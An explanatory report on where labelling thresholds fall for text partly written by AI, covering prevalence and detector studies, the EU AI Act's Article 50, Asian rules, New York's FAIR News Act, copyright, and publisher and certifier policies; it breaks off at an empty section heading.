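# Where disclosure thresholds should fall for partly machine-written text

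## Why is it hard to say whether a text is AI-generated?

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them for everything from fixing the commas in an email to writing whole articles. Lawmakers, publishers and websites have responded with rules that require a label on AI-generated text. These rules are simple to apply when a person or a model wrote the whole text. But many texts are *mixed texts*, whose final wording comes partly from a person and partly from a language model. To cover these, a labelling rule needs a *disclosure threshold*, the point at which the machine's involvement becomes enough to require a label.

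Food and trade regulators faced a similar problem long before computers. A wine may be made with grapes from several vineyards, and a bicycle may have parts from five countries, yet the label still has to name a grape or a place.

### How common machine-written and mixed text is

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) counts pages on the English-language web that were written at least partly with AI. Pew took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots, dated January 2021 to July 2026, in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. It ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a detector that returns a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. That low cut-off includes pages that a model only helped to write or edit.

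In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages crossed the threshold. That figure includes pages written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which lower it. Among pages dated after the release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset. About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT also crossed the threshold, so a little of the total is probably error. The share also varied by type of site in the 2026 samples, from about 9% on .com addresses to 4.6% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov.

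Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from 5.1 million pages in all languages that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and about 33% of English-only pages. The overall figure is about three times Pew's, even though they used the same archive only one month later and relied heavily on the same detector. Unlike Pew, they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, added another detector for English pages, and corrected for both false alarms and misses. It is not clear how much of the gap each choice explains. They also estimated that the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

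Both studies group edited pages with wholly machine-written ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough split, based on an audit of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. The study used a commercial detector from Pangram, whose founder is one of its authors. The detector classed 5.2% of articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, so mixed articles made up more than two-fifths of those flagged. When the researchers read 200 flagged articles by hand, seven disclosed any use of AI. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot infer what the model did in a mixed article.

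### How a person and a model share the work

In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writing as a loop, in which a writer plans what to express, turns the plan into language, reviews the result and keeps switching between these activities. Researchers still use the theory, for instance in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people who revise machine drafts. A model can now step in anywhere in the loop. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, cite earlier work on models that help with planning, gathering information, drafting and reviewing. The main kinds of help look like this:

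| Kind of help | What the model does | Whose words end up in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suggests topics, angles or arguments | The person's |
| Outline | Puts the points in order | The person's |
| Draft | Writes the first full version | The model's, except where the person rewrites |
| Rewriting | Recasts the person's sentences or paragraphs | Largely the model's |
| Polishing | Corrects grammar and smooths phrasing | Largely the person's |
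| Translation | Turns a finished text into another language | The model's |
| Checking | Comments on facts, logic and gaps | The person's |

The right-hand column is a poor guide to who did the thinking. In a machine translation, the model supplies every word, but the writer may have supplied every idea. When a person writes up a model's outline, the person supplies the words, but most of the ideas may be the model's. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and models took different roles in planning, writing, reviewing and revising. People who wrote from an AI plan stayed close to it, and their texts were less diverse than texts planned by people. People who only reviewed a draft still added original ideas to it.

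Real articles often combine several kinds of help. Cable's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* logs how one University of Kent blog article was written. Cable wrote the first draft by hand, photographed the notebook and had ChatGPT type it up. ChatGPT then commented on the argument and proposed copy-edits, which Cable approved one by one. Cable also tried its suggestions for the occasional unclear sentence, pasted in those that seemed better, showed the piece to a colleague and edited it again. A disclosure rule applied literally could count nearly the whole article as machine output because ChatGPT typed it, though few people would call ChatGPT its author.

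Writers sometimes misjudge how much of a text is their own. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) described using a model's draft as a framework and altering it to their taste. They felt in charge and saw the AI as only a tool, but their finished texts stayed close to the model's draft.

### Why the wording does not settle it

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, think the extremes are fairly clear. A document that a person finished and then had a model polish is the person's work, while very little of the work is theirs if they typed a short prompt and got back pages of text. There is a large grey area between these cases, and readers often can't tell from the finished text where it falls, because a detailed input and a sparse one can produce the same output. A paragraph about a flood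 may have begun as a reporter's full page of observations or as a one-line request.

Style gives some clues to whether a text is AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human-written and machine-written texts, and in 273,420 versions of human texts that models had edited. The eight types of editing ranged from grammar fixes to paraphrase and added detail. Texts that a model wrote from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and higher entropy, which roughly means that their word use was more even. Editing, by contrast, made vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy. Style could therefore separate edited texts from generated ones, but it was much worse at separating edited texts from untouched human writing. Detectors that use neural networks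 were better at detecting edits. But even a perfect detector of that sort would miss an idea that a person took from a model and put in their own words, because it detects only the model's phrasing.

Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 of their newspaper articles from English into 12 other languages and ran the detector again. The scores for AI involvement fell by 13% on average, and translation hid signs of AI far more often than it created them. The detector generally still labeled human-written articles as human, even though a model had produced every word of the translation. Whether that label is correct depends on whether it is meant to show who reported the story or who chose the words.

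In serious disputes, people look for evidence beyond the text. In October 2026 *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story for which Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the prize's investigators spent a month interviewing the people involved and reviewing drafts and document timestamps. They established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, and the award stood. A Pangram test of the novel *Shy Girl* suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, the author, Mia Ballard, denies using AI and blames an editor for the passages in question. Several people may work on a book, and a detector score does not identify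 which of them, if any, used a model.

### Three sample texts

Three invented texts, each 1,000 words long, make the problem easier to handle.

- **Text A.** A person writes all of it. A model then polishes it, changing 300 words without changing the meaning.
- **Text B.** A model drafts it from a person's 150 words of notes. The person checks the facts and rewrites 400 words.
- **Text C.** A person writes 950 words. A model writes the other 50, and those 50 carry the central claim.

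By word count, the model wrote 30% of the final version of Text A, 60% of Text B and 5% of Text C. This ranking is a bit odd, because the model contributed no ideas to Text A, yet its share there is six times its share of Text C. If Text C is an opinion piece against closing a library, the model's 50 words might be the argument that closing it would save no money, while the rest only sets the scene. Text B is awkward in another way, because the model wrote most of the wording but a person decided what the text should cover and made sure it was true.

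### What a label is for

Which of the three needs a label depends on the label's purpose, and people who call for labels have at least three purposes in mind.

One purpose of disclosure is to prevent deception. For this purpose, the threshold depends on what readers take for granted, which varies with the kind of text. Cable points out that nobody automatically distrusts a politician for reading an elegant speech that someone else wrote. But an employer reads a cover letter partly to judge the applicant, so if Text B were a cover letter, the employer could easily be misled about the applicant's writing. Hardly anyone would feel cheated if it were a notice about roadworks.

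A label can also warn readers that a text may be unreliable, because models sometimes invent facts. Russell and colleagues found invented facts in 41% of the newspaper articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated, and calculated that these articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain them as human-written news. For this purpose, whether somebody checked the machine-written words matters more than how many there are. Text B has been fact-checked, so a warning on it would do little good. Text C may deserve one if nobody checked the claim in its 50 machine-written words.

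Other people want labels to credit or protect human work. Fang and colleagues compare this with the way co-authors acknowledge one another, which is as much about fairness as information. Xie and colleagues note that labels matter particularly in schools, research and the arts because these fields reward originality. For this purpose, Text B is the hard case even if it is accurate, since a prize jury or a teacher wants to know who wrote it. Text A seems mostly acceptable, although a writing teacher might object even to that. Labels can also put honest writers at a disadvantage, as Fang and colleagues cite evidence that readers tend to value a text less once they see that AI contributed to it.

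A single label can hardly serve all three purposes well. A threshold that suits the teacher would put warnings on a lot of accurate, carefully checked text, and readers looking for a signal of reliability would learn to ignore the warnings.

### Two families of rule

Whatever the purpose, somebody has to turn it into a rule. Older regimes offer two families.

A *percentage rule* grants or requires a label when a measured share of a product passes a threshold. The International Trade Administration's *Determining Origin* describes such a rule in customs duty for American traders. For example, a wooden chair from Oman worth $100 when it enters the United States qualifies for the lower duty under the two countries' trade agreement only if at least $35 of that value comes from materials and direct processing in Oman or the United States. The $100 is the *denominator*, the total against which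 the share is measured. For text, the matching quantity is the *machine share*, the part attributed to a model. It depends on whether one counts words, sentences or ideas, and on whether the denominator is the final text or everything anyone wrote along the way.

A *transformation test* is met when a step of work turns the product into something different in kind, whatever that step's share. In an example from the same guide, a bakery makes cookies from sugar, flour, dairy products and nuts that come from four other countries. The cookies' origin is the bakery's country, because baking made a new type of good. If a factory mixes and freezes vegetables from several countries, they are still the same vegetables, so the label must give the origin of each. The families can also be combined. The Omani chair, for example, has to be a new or different article as well as meet the 35% requirement.

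A transformation test for text would depend on whether the model substantially changed the material, as baking does, or left it largely the same, as freezing does. Text A looks like freezing. Text B looks more like baking, because the model turned 150 words of notes into an article, but the person then rewrote 400 words of it, which makes the classification less clear.

We can compare rules of either family by whether anyone can enforce them, how people can game them, and what readers understand by the resulting label. The Caine Prize needed a month to look into one short story, far longer than a regulator could spend on an ordinary web page. Gaming a rule can take almost no effort. If the law required a label at a machine share of 30%, a writer with 310 machine-written words in a text of 1,000 could avoid it by replacing eleven of them, and no reader would notice. Readers may also draw the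 wrong conclusion from a correctly applied label. Someone who sees "AI-generated" on Text A may suppose that a machine made up its contents, and someone who sees no label on Text C will probably credit a person with the one claim in it that a machine wrote.

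## Which texts do current laws require to be labelled?

None of the main AI-labelling laws sets a percentage threshold like the 30% in the last example. The European Union's rule depends on what the model did to the text and on whether a person then took responsibility for it. The rule in a New York bill that has passed the state legislature depends largely on whether a person counts as the text's author. The same article can need a label under one rule but not the other.

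### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. A *provider* develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Under Article 50(2), providers must put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate, such as a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. A *deployer* uses an AI system professionally, as a newspaper does when its reporters draft with a chatbot. Under Article 50(4), deployers must put a visible label on AI-generated or AI-manipulated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

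The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, give the fullest explanation of both duties. The Commission wrote them to guide the authorities that enforce the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Many people who write with AI have neither duty. Someone who uses a model for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only hosts other people's posts. When a staff journalist uses a chatbot under a newspaper's instructions, the newspaper is the deployer.

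### Where editing ends

A provider isn't exempt from marking a text just because a person wrote some of it. In the Commission's reading, content that mixes human and machine material still counts as synthetic if the machine's part goes beyond *standard editing*. Standard editing means preparing an existing text for publication through small changes to its grammar, readability, quality or format, without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the text in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Act also exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and the Commission applies much the same criteria to that exception.

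In the guidelines' examples, a provider need not mark text when a model has corrected its spelling, lightly polished its phrasing, transcribed it from a conversation or translated it. The provider must mark a summary, or a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning. Single words, image captions and source code fall outside the duty.

The Commission's test is how much the machine transforms a text, not how many of its words the machine wrote. It treats machine translation of an article as a minor alteration because the meaning is still the writer's, even though the machine wrote every word. A 60-word machine summary of the same article needs a mark even if half its phrases come from the original.

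It is less clear when a change of style requires a mark. Under the Commission's definition, a material change to style alone goes beyond standard editing. But its examples exempt "minor stylistic polishing", and the rewrites listed as needing a mark change style, structure *and* meaning. If a reporter asks a model to liven up a dry account of a council meeting, and the model recasts every sentence but keeps every fact, the definition suggests the text needs a mark, while the examples leave the question open. The Commission wants such changes assessed case by case, based on factors such as the format, the type of content and the effect on meaning, style or intent.

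The exemption is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which may proofread one text and rewrite the next. It covers only outputs with minor changes, so the provider has to identify those automatically or mark everything. If the provider marks everything, anyone who later checks a proofread essay will learn that AI was involved, but not that it only corrected the punctuation.

The only number in the EU scheme is a length threshold, found in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies Article 50. According to a law firm's summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code calls for a watermark in free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, only above 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 English words. Watermarks are unreliable in shorter text. The threshold does not depend on how much a person contributed, so a 100-word announcement written entirely by a model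 could go without a watermark.

### Published text and human review

The deployer's duty covers a narrower range of texts. The text must be available to a fairly large number of unrelated readers, which rules out internal memos and private letters. It must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter of public interest. The Commission reads that phrase broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may debate. A lifestyle site's comparison of diets for a particular disease qualifies, and so does an investor report on a listed company's website. Fantasy novels do not qualify, and advertisements do so only if they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

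Even a text on these subjects needs no label if it meets the *human review exception*. Someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. A reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. An editor must have the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and must use it in practice. A spell-check, an automated review, a cursory approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. The Commission also expects publishers to make the responsible party's contact details easy to find.

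The exception no longer applies if a model makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Suppose an editor approves a story about a hospital closure, and the website's software then generates a three-sentence summary for the front page. The summary needs a label unless somebody reviews it as well, even though the story doesn't need one.

Often only one of the two duties, the provider's or the deployer's, applies to a text. In the cases below, nobody reviews the text after the model generates or edits it.

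| What the model did | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar of a person's news article | No | Unclear, since Article 50(4) has no exception for standard editing |
| Translated a person's news article | No | Apparently yes |
| Summarised a person's news article | Yes | Yes |
| Wrote a fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| Wrote a consultant's private advice to a client | Yes | No |

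The Commission exempts translation from marking, but lists a translated article that a person has reviewed among the texts that benefit from the human review exception to labelling. Such an article would not need the exception if translations never had to be labelled. A newspaper that publishes unreviewed machine translations of its public-affairs coverage should therefore probably label them, even though the translation tool's provider did not have to mark them.

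Article 50(4) thus combines the transformation test with a responsibility test. A model's changes bring a text under the rule, but accountable human review exempts it. A newspaper doesn't need to label an article about the town budget that a model wrote entirely, if an editor checks it properly and the company takes responsibility for it. The newspaper must label a similar article written mostly by a person if a model added the rest and nobody checked the result.

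There is a good case for this exception. Most readers of a budget story want to know whether the figures are right and whom to complain to if they are wrong, and the exception rewards publishers who take care of both. But it fits badly with the label's official purpose. The Code of Practice says the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Checking an article's facts makes it more trustworthy but doesn't change where it came from, so the absence of a label doesn't tell readers whether a person or a machine wrote the budget story.

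### From two categories to three icons

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to comply with both duties. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply.

The first draft, from December 2025, addressed mixed text more directly by requiring publishers to sort their content into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content came from the system alone, without authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" content had mixed origins, and included text in which a model rewrote or summarised a person's writing or added passages to it.

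A scheme like this needs a threshold between assisted and fully generated text as well as one between labelled and unlabelled text, and the extra threshold is no easier to place. If a reporter gives a model 500 words of notes and gets back an article of the same length, the article's category depends on whether the notes count as a long prompt or as human-authored material. According to Freshfields, the final Code drops the two categories and deals mainly with what a label should look like and where it should go.

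The Code's icons preserve part of the distinction. Anyone may use the three icons, and publishers can also design an equivalent label. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), one icon is for content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control. Another is for existing human-made content altered with AI, and the third is a basic icon for general disclosure.

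The descriptions fit text that a person writes and a model then alters. They fit less well when a model writes the draft and a person reworks it, as in Text B, because the result is neither entirely machine-made nor human-made content that AI altered. A publisher could use the basic icon for such a text, but that icon does not explain who did what. It may also be the least informative option, since icons with an explicit word such as "modified" did better in user tests than those without one.

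The Code is more flexible about position and allows a publisher, where appropriate, to label only the part of a text that a model generated or manipulated. In Text C, the label could go beside the 50 machine-written words instead of at the top of the article. Unlike a label at the top, it would direct the reader to the central claim.

Under the Code, publishers outside the regulated media must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe how their review works if they rely on the human review exception. They do not have to document the review of each text.

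Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output, but publishers got no extension. Publishers need not label texts they published before 2 August, but if a model wrote an article in July and a website published it in September without review, the website had to label it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

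### Edited text in China, South Korea and India

Since 2025, three Asian countries have introduced labelling rules that differ from the EU's, and from one another, in how they treat partly generated text.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are the strictest of the three for text. They cover text that AI generates or synthesises, with no minimum share and no exemption like the EU's for standard editing. Services such as chatbots and writing assistants must add a visible notice, and the earlier regulation that defines these services includes tools that edit text as well as tools that generate it. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms then label a post as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. The choice of label depends on the strength of the evidence, such as hidden data in the file or the user's declaration,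 and not on how much of the text a machine wrote, so a lightly edited essay and a wholly generated one could carry the same notice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell people that the output is AI-generated. Under the government's guidance, those who only use such a service to make their own content do not have to label it. A newspaper that drafts an article with another company's chatbot therefore does not have to label the article, however much of it the chatbot wrote, so the question of how to treat partly machine-written text hardly arises under the law.

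India's 2026 amendment to its rules for online platforms does not require labels on plain text, such as an AI-written article, because it defines synthetic content as audio, visual or audio-visual material that seems real. It also exempts routine, good-faith editing that does not materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original. Unlike the EU definition, this exemption does not mention style. If a country applied it to text, the livelier account of the council meeting would clearly be exempt.

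### New York's FAIR News Act

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025), bill S8451-B. It would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. Audio would need a spoken notice at the start. The bill covers any outlet whose content people can access in New York, from television stations to newsletters and podcasts.

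The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop violations without proving that they harmed anyone. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. These penalties are far below the EU's maximum, but they would add up quickly for a site that publishes dozens of unlabelled articles a day.

The bill does not define "substantially". In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, says it is unclear whether polishing grammar with AI is acceptable while using it for research is not. Schellmann also doubts that a regulator could determine how much AI was used in each article. The wording allows for a word count, a judgement about ideas, or a test like the EU's, and these would produce different results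 for the same article.

Earlier versions of the bill also mandated human oversight of AI systems in newsrooms. The legislature removed that requirement, along with protections for jobs and for journalists' sources. In the final version, an editor's review does not affect whether an article needs a label. The only exemption is for content eligible for copyright registration.

### What the copyright exemption means

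In the United States, copyright protects only what human authors create. The US Copyright Office explained how this applies to AI in guidance in March 2023 and a report in January 2025. Someone who only writes prompts is generally not the author of the model's output, because prompts give too little control over the wording. But a person can hold copyright in the passages they wrote, any of their own writing that is still recognisable in the output, and their creative changes to machine-written text. They can also hold copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of machine-written passages. A writer does not lose copyright merely by using a model as an assistant.

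People who apply for registration must disclose AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* (too small to count) and exclude it from their claim. At a public webinar in 2023, the Office explained that the test is whether the material would be creative enough for copyright on its own if a person had written it. A few corrected commas are de minimis, but an original paragraph usually isn't, even in a 400-page book, because the test doesn't consider how much the writer contributed to the rest of the work.

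A text can contain more than a de minimis amount of AI material and keep New York's exemption, because disclosure to the Copyright Office is separate from eligibility for registration. A writer who discloses and excludes a machine-written paragraph can still register the rest of the book. Eligibility requires only enough human authorship somewhere in the work.

Copyright registration can require very little human authorship. The Copyright Office has registered a novel that Elisa Shupe produced with extensive help from ChatGPT. The registration covers Shupe's selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated text, but not the sentences themselves. If this kind of copyright satisfies the New York bill, a news site could avoid the label by having an editor choose and arrange a model's paragraphs with some creativity.

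The exemption applies if "the content" is eligible, but the bill leaves open whether that means a whole article or each part of it, which may also affect whether a label is required. Suppose a person writes a long report and a model writes the summary box above it. The page as a whole is eligible and needs no label, but the summary box on its own probably has no human author and would need one.

On the more generous reading of the exemption, few items would need a label. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* opposes the bill but predicts that it may have little practical effect, because nearly all broadcast content is eligible for copyright. The word "substantially" suggests a threshold near the middle of the range, but the exemption, read this way, moves it close to the top, where a model wrote the piece and no person added anything creative.

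The EU rule and the New York bill can give opposite results. If a model writes an article about a school budget from a one-line prompt and an editor checks it carefully without changing a word, the EU rule requires no label, because the editor reviewed the article's substance and the newspaper is responsible for it. The New York bill would probably require one, because no person wrote any of the article. If a reporter and a model write an article together and nobody checks it, the EU rule requires a label, but the New York bill would exempt the article if the reporter's part is original enough. The EU rule is better suited to warning readers about unreliable text, and the New York bill to protecting human work. The bill's statement of intent mentions both aims, along with a strong government interest in preserving "human news work".

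Newsrooms would have trouble applying the exemption either way. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that human authorship is a case-by-case question in federal copyright law, and that editors would have to answer it for every article, image and broadcast segment. It predicts that cautious newsrooms would either label everything or stop using AI, and that small newsrooms would suffer most because they can't afford the legal advice. Labelling everything seems more likely at outlets that already rely on AI, since a label takes almost no effort to add. Readers would then see the label even on articles in which a model had done very little, which would make it less useful.

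### Free speech and the governor's decision

Opponents also object that the state should not tell news organisations what to print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that a compulsory label forces newsrooms to take a position in a public controversy over one technology. He also worries that a court could use an injunction to halt publication. According to AEI's *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, courts would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. The article cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects editors' decisions about what goes into a newspaper.

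New York already requires labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements, but that law is a weak precedent for labelling journalism because, as Rottman notes, commercial speech has less constitutional protection.

Supporters reply that voluntary standards have not been enough. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, argues that newsrooms can ignore or rewrite their own AI guidelines because nobody can enforce them. The bill's sponsors and several entertainment unions say in the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) that disclosure will restore public trust in journalism. Senator Patricia Fahy, one of the sponsors, told The Post-Journal (2026) about a website that reported the bill's passage when Fahy had only just introduced it. Fahy said that the story was clearly AI-generated and that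 the site named no directors or source.

These are arguments that readers need the label, but the constitutional objection would stand even if the label were useful. Fahy's example also shows a practical weakness, because the attorney general would find it much harder to track down and fine an anonymous website than an established newspaper.

On 4 November 2026 the bill was one of 388 awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror* (2026), which urged her to approve it. She has until 31 December to decide. If she signs, the law takes effect 60 days later.

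In November, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and would have covered artistic and expressive content, which could raise free-speech problems. The FAIR News Act avoids some of these problems because it applies only to news media. However, its definition of news media includes "entertainment reports or programming", so it may also cover content that isn't news.

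## Where do publishers, platforms and certifiers draw the line?

An author who publishes an ebook through Amazon has to tell the company about any AI-generated text, whatever the law in their country requires. Publishers, platforms and groups that certify human writing have had to write their own definitions of AI-generated or human-written text. These definitions may depend on who wrote the first draft, how much machine wording remains, what kind of work the model did, or who takes responsibility for the result, so two organizations may classify the same manuscript differently.

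### Amazon and the first draft

Amazon added its disclosure rule to the guidelines for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, around September 2023, when Cader (2023) reported it in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*. The current version of Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* classes text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Text is AI-assisted, and need not be reported, if the author wrote it and used AI only to brainstorm or to edit, check or otherwise improve it.

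Under Amazon's rule, the order of work therefore matters more than the amount. A novelist who spends a month rewriting a model's draft still has to report it, but apparently doesn't have to report a model's one-minute rewrite of their own draft. There is some reason to give the first draft this much weight, since people in the co-writing study described earlier who started from a model's draft stayed close to it, even though they felt in charge. Still, the rule makes no exception for a writer who replaces every sentence.

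It also has no minimum amount, so one machine-written page in a 400-page book counts. Machine translations count too, although the European Commission doesn't expect providers to mark them. The word "improve" is harder to apply. Suppose a novelist asks a model to make a thin scene more vivid, and it adds three paragraphs. On a literal reading, the novelist should report those paragraphs because the model created them, even though the scene was the novelist's own. Many authors would probably call this editing.

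Authors make the declaration to Amazon, and the guidelines do not require a label that shoppers can see.

### The Authors Guild and the "trifling" amount

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, certifies human writing instead of labelling machine writing. Since January 2025 it has offered a "Human Authored" mark that authors can print on their books. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, people must have written all but a trifling (*de minimis*) amount of the text. Spelling and grammar tools that change single words are acceptable. A book is ineligible if a model rewrote full sentences, or if an editing tool added text or appreciably changed it instead of only correcting errors.

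The Guild takes its idea of de minimis from the Copyright Office, but the consequence of exceeding the limit is harsher. An author registering a copyright can exclude the machine-written passages, but under the Guild's rule they make the whole book ineligible.

The Authors Guild has already narrowed the AI uses its certification allows. The original terms let authors use AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining, or any purposes other than generating text". After authors complained, the Guild accepted in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that "outlining" could cover a detailed machine-made outline that replaced human creativity and strongly influenced the manuscript. It removed both "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. In its FAQ, the Guild now accepts them only at a very high level and says that using AI to develop characters and plot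 is outside the "spirit" of the mark.

This leaves a gap, because the definition still covers only the text. An author who takes a whole plot from a model and writes every word by hand seems to meet the definition while going against its spirit. The line also differs between countries. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own "Human Authored" logo in March 2026, in partnership with the Guild. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* lists brainstorming and research among the uses the logo permits.

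The Guild verifies authors' identities but doesn't check their manuscripts, because it knows of no truly reliable test. Authors sign an agreement instead, and a false claim is a breach of contract and a trademark infringement. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* calls such schemes deceptive, since readers will assume somebody checked the book. The Guild points out that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. Unlike a publisher, though, a reader who sees a logo on a cover may not know that it relies on a promise.

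### Badges with a number

The "Not By AI" badge was originally for articles that contained less than 10% AI output, according to the wording Willison (2023) quotes in *Not By AI*. Under the later wording in Not By AI's *Your AI-free Content Deserves a Badge*, creators qualify if they estimate that humans created at least 90% of their content, which may be an essay, a book or a whole website.

The change makes the denominator much more flexible. A blogger who wrote nine posts and had ChatGPT write a tenth post of the same length could apparently put the badge on the whole site, including the ChatGPT post's page. That post would not have qualified under the 2023 wording.

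Some machine work also counts towards the human 90%. The rule allows AI for inspiration, correcting typos, search-engine tags and supporting legal documents such as a privacy policy. The badge's founder, Allen Hsu, told Dragovic in *Championing Authenticity in the AI Era* that translation was allowed too, but the blog post *sought by ai* quotes a later notice that withdrew this allowance from 1 March 2025. An essay that a person wrote and a model translated may therefore no longer qualify for the badge.

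A 90% rule is generous. The novelist Rie Kudan said in 2024 that 5% of her award-winning book came word for word from ChatGPT (Malone, *Writers and Artists Need a Way to Label AI Use*), which would be ten pages of a 200-page novel. The book would qualify for the "Not By AI" badge under that rule, but probably not for the Guild's mark, and Amazon would require the author to report the passages.

Other certifiers chose different numbers. Authortegrity, which Writer Beware listed as "on hold" in January 2026, defined a human-authored book as one with at least 50% human-created content. Verify My Writing issues a seal if the detector Pangram gives a manuscript a "human score" of 95 or more. The two figures are not comparable, because the first describes how much of the content humans created and the second is a detector's estimate from the finished text. Travel Between the Pages' *Human Authored*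 (2026) reports that another British company, Books by People, offers publishers an "Organic Literature Certification". The name borrows from food labels and doesn't include a number.

### Academic publishers and the kind of task

Academic publishers often distinguish between the tasks that a model performs. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) reviews their policies. Springer Nature separates AI-assisted copy editing from generative editorial work, much as the EU separates standard editing from generation. The Association for Computing Machinery lets authors create content with AI if they fully disclose it. Under guidance from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, authors must name the AI system, identify the sections that contain AI-generated content and briefly explain how extensively they used it.

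Some institutions require disclosure of every use of AI. CNPq, Brazil's national research council, issued a policy in March 2026 that requires researchers to declare any use of generative AI, at any stage of their research, and its purpose. APS Press, the publishing arm of the American Philosophical Society, tells authors to disclose any use of AI tools to their editor, and its staff decide whether the use is acceptable. It does not accept work written by generative AI.

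A duty to report everything avoids arguments about where editing ends, but it can produce statements that give readers very little information. Xexéo's example is "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript", which is true whether the model fixed commas or shaped the argument. Resnik and Hosseini, whose work Xexéo discusses, think the duty should depend on whether the use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. This would spare authors a lot of paperwork, but they would have to decide what was significant.

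What the AI was used for also matters outside universities. In *Made by Humans*, Auerbach proposes a mark for creative work that generative AI neither originated nor materially transformed. Work that began as a machine-written draft would not qualify, however thoroughly a person reworked it.

Academic publishers require disclosure even when a human takes responsibility for the text, whereas the EU accepts that responsibility as a substitute. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Human authors are therefore responsible for the whole paper, and they must disclose relevant AI use even if they have carefully checked the machine-written text.

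### Substack's scan

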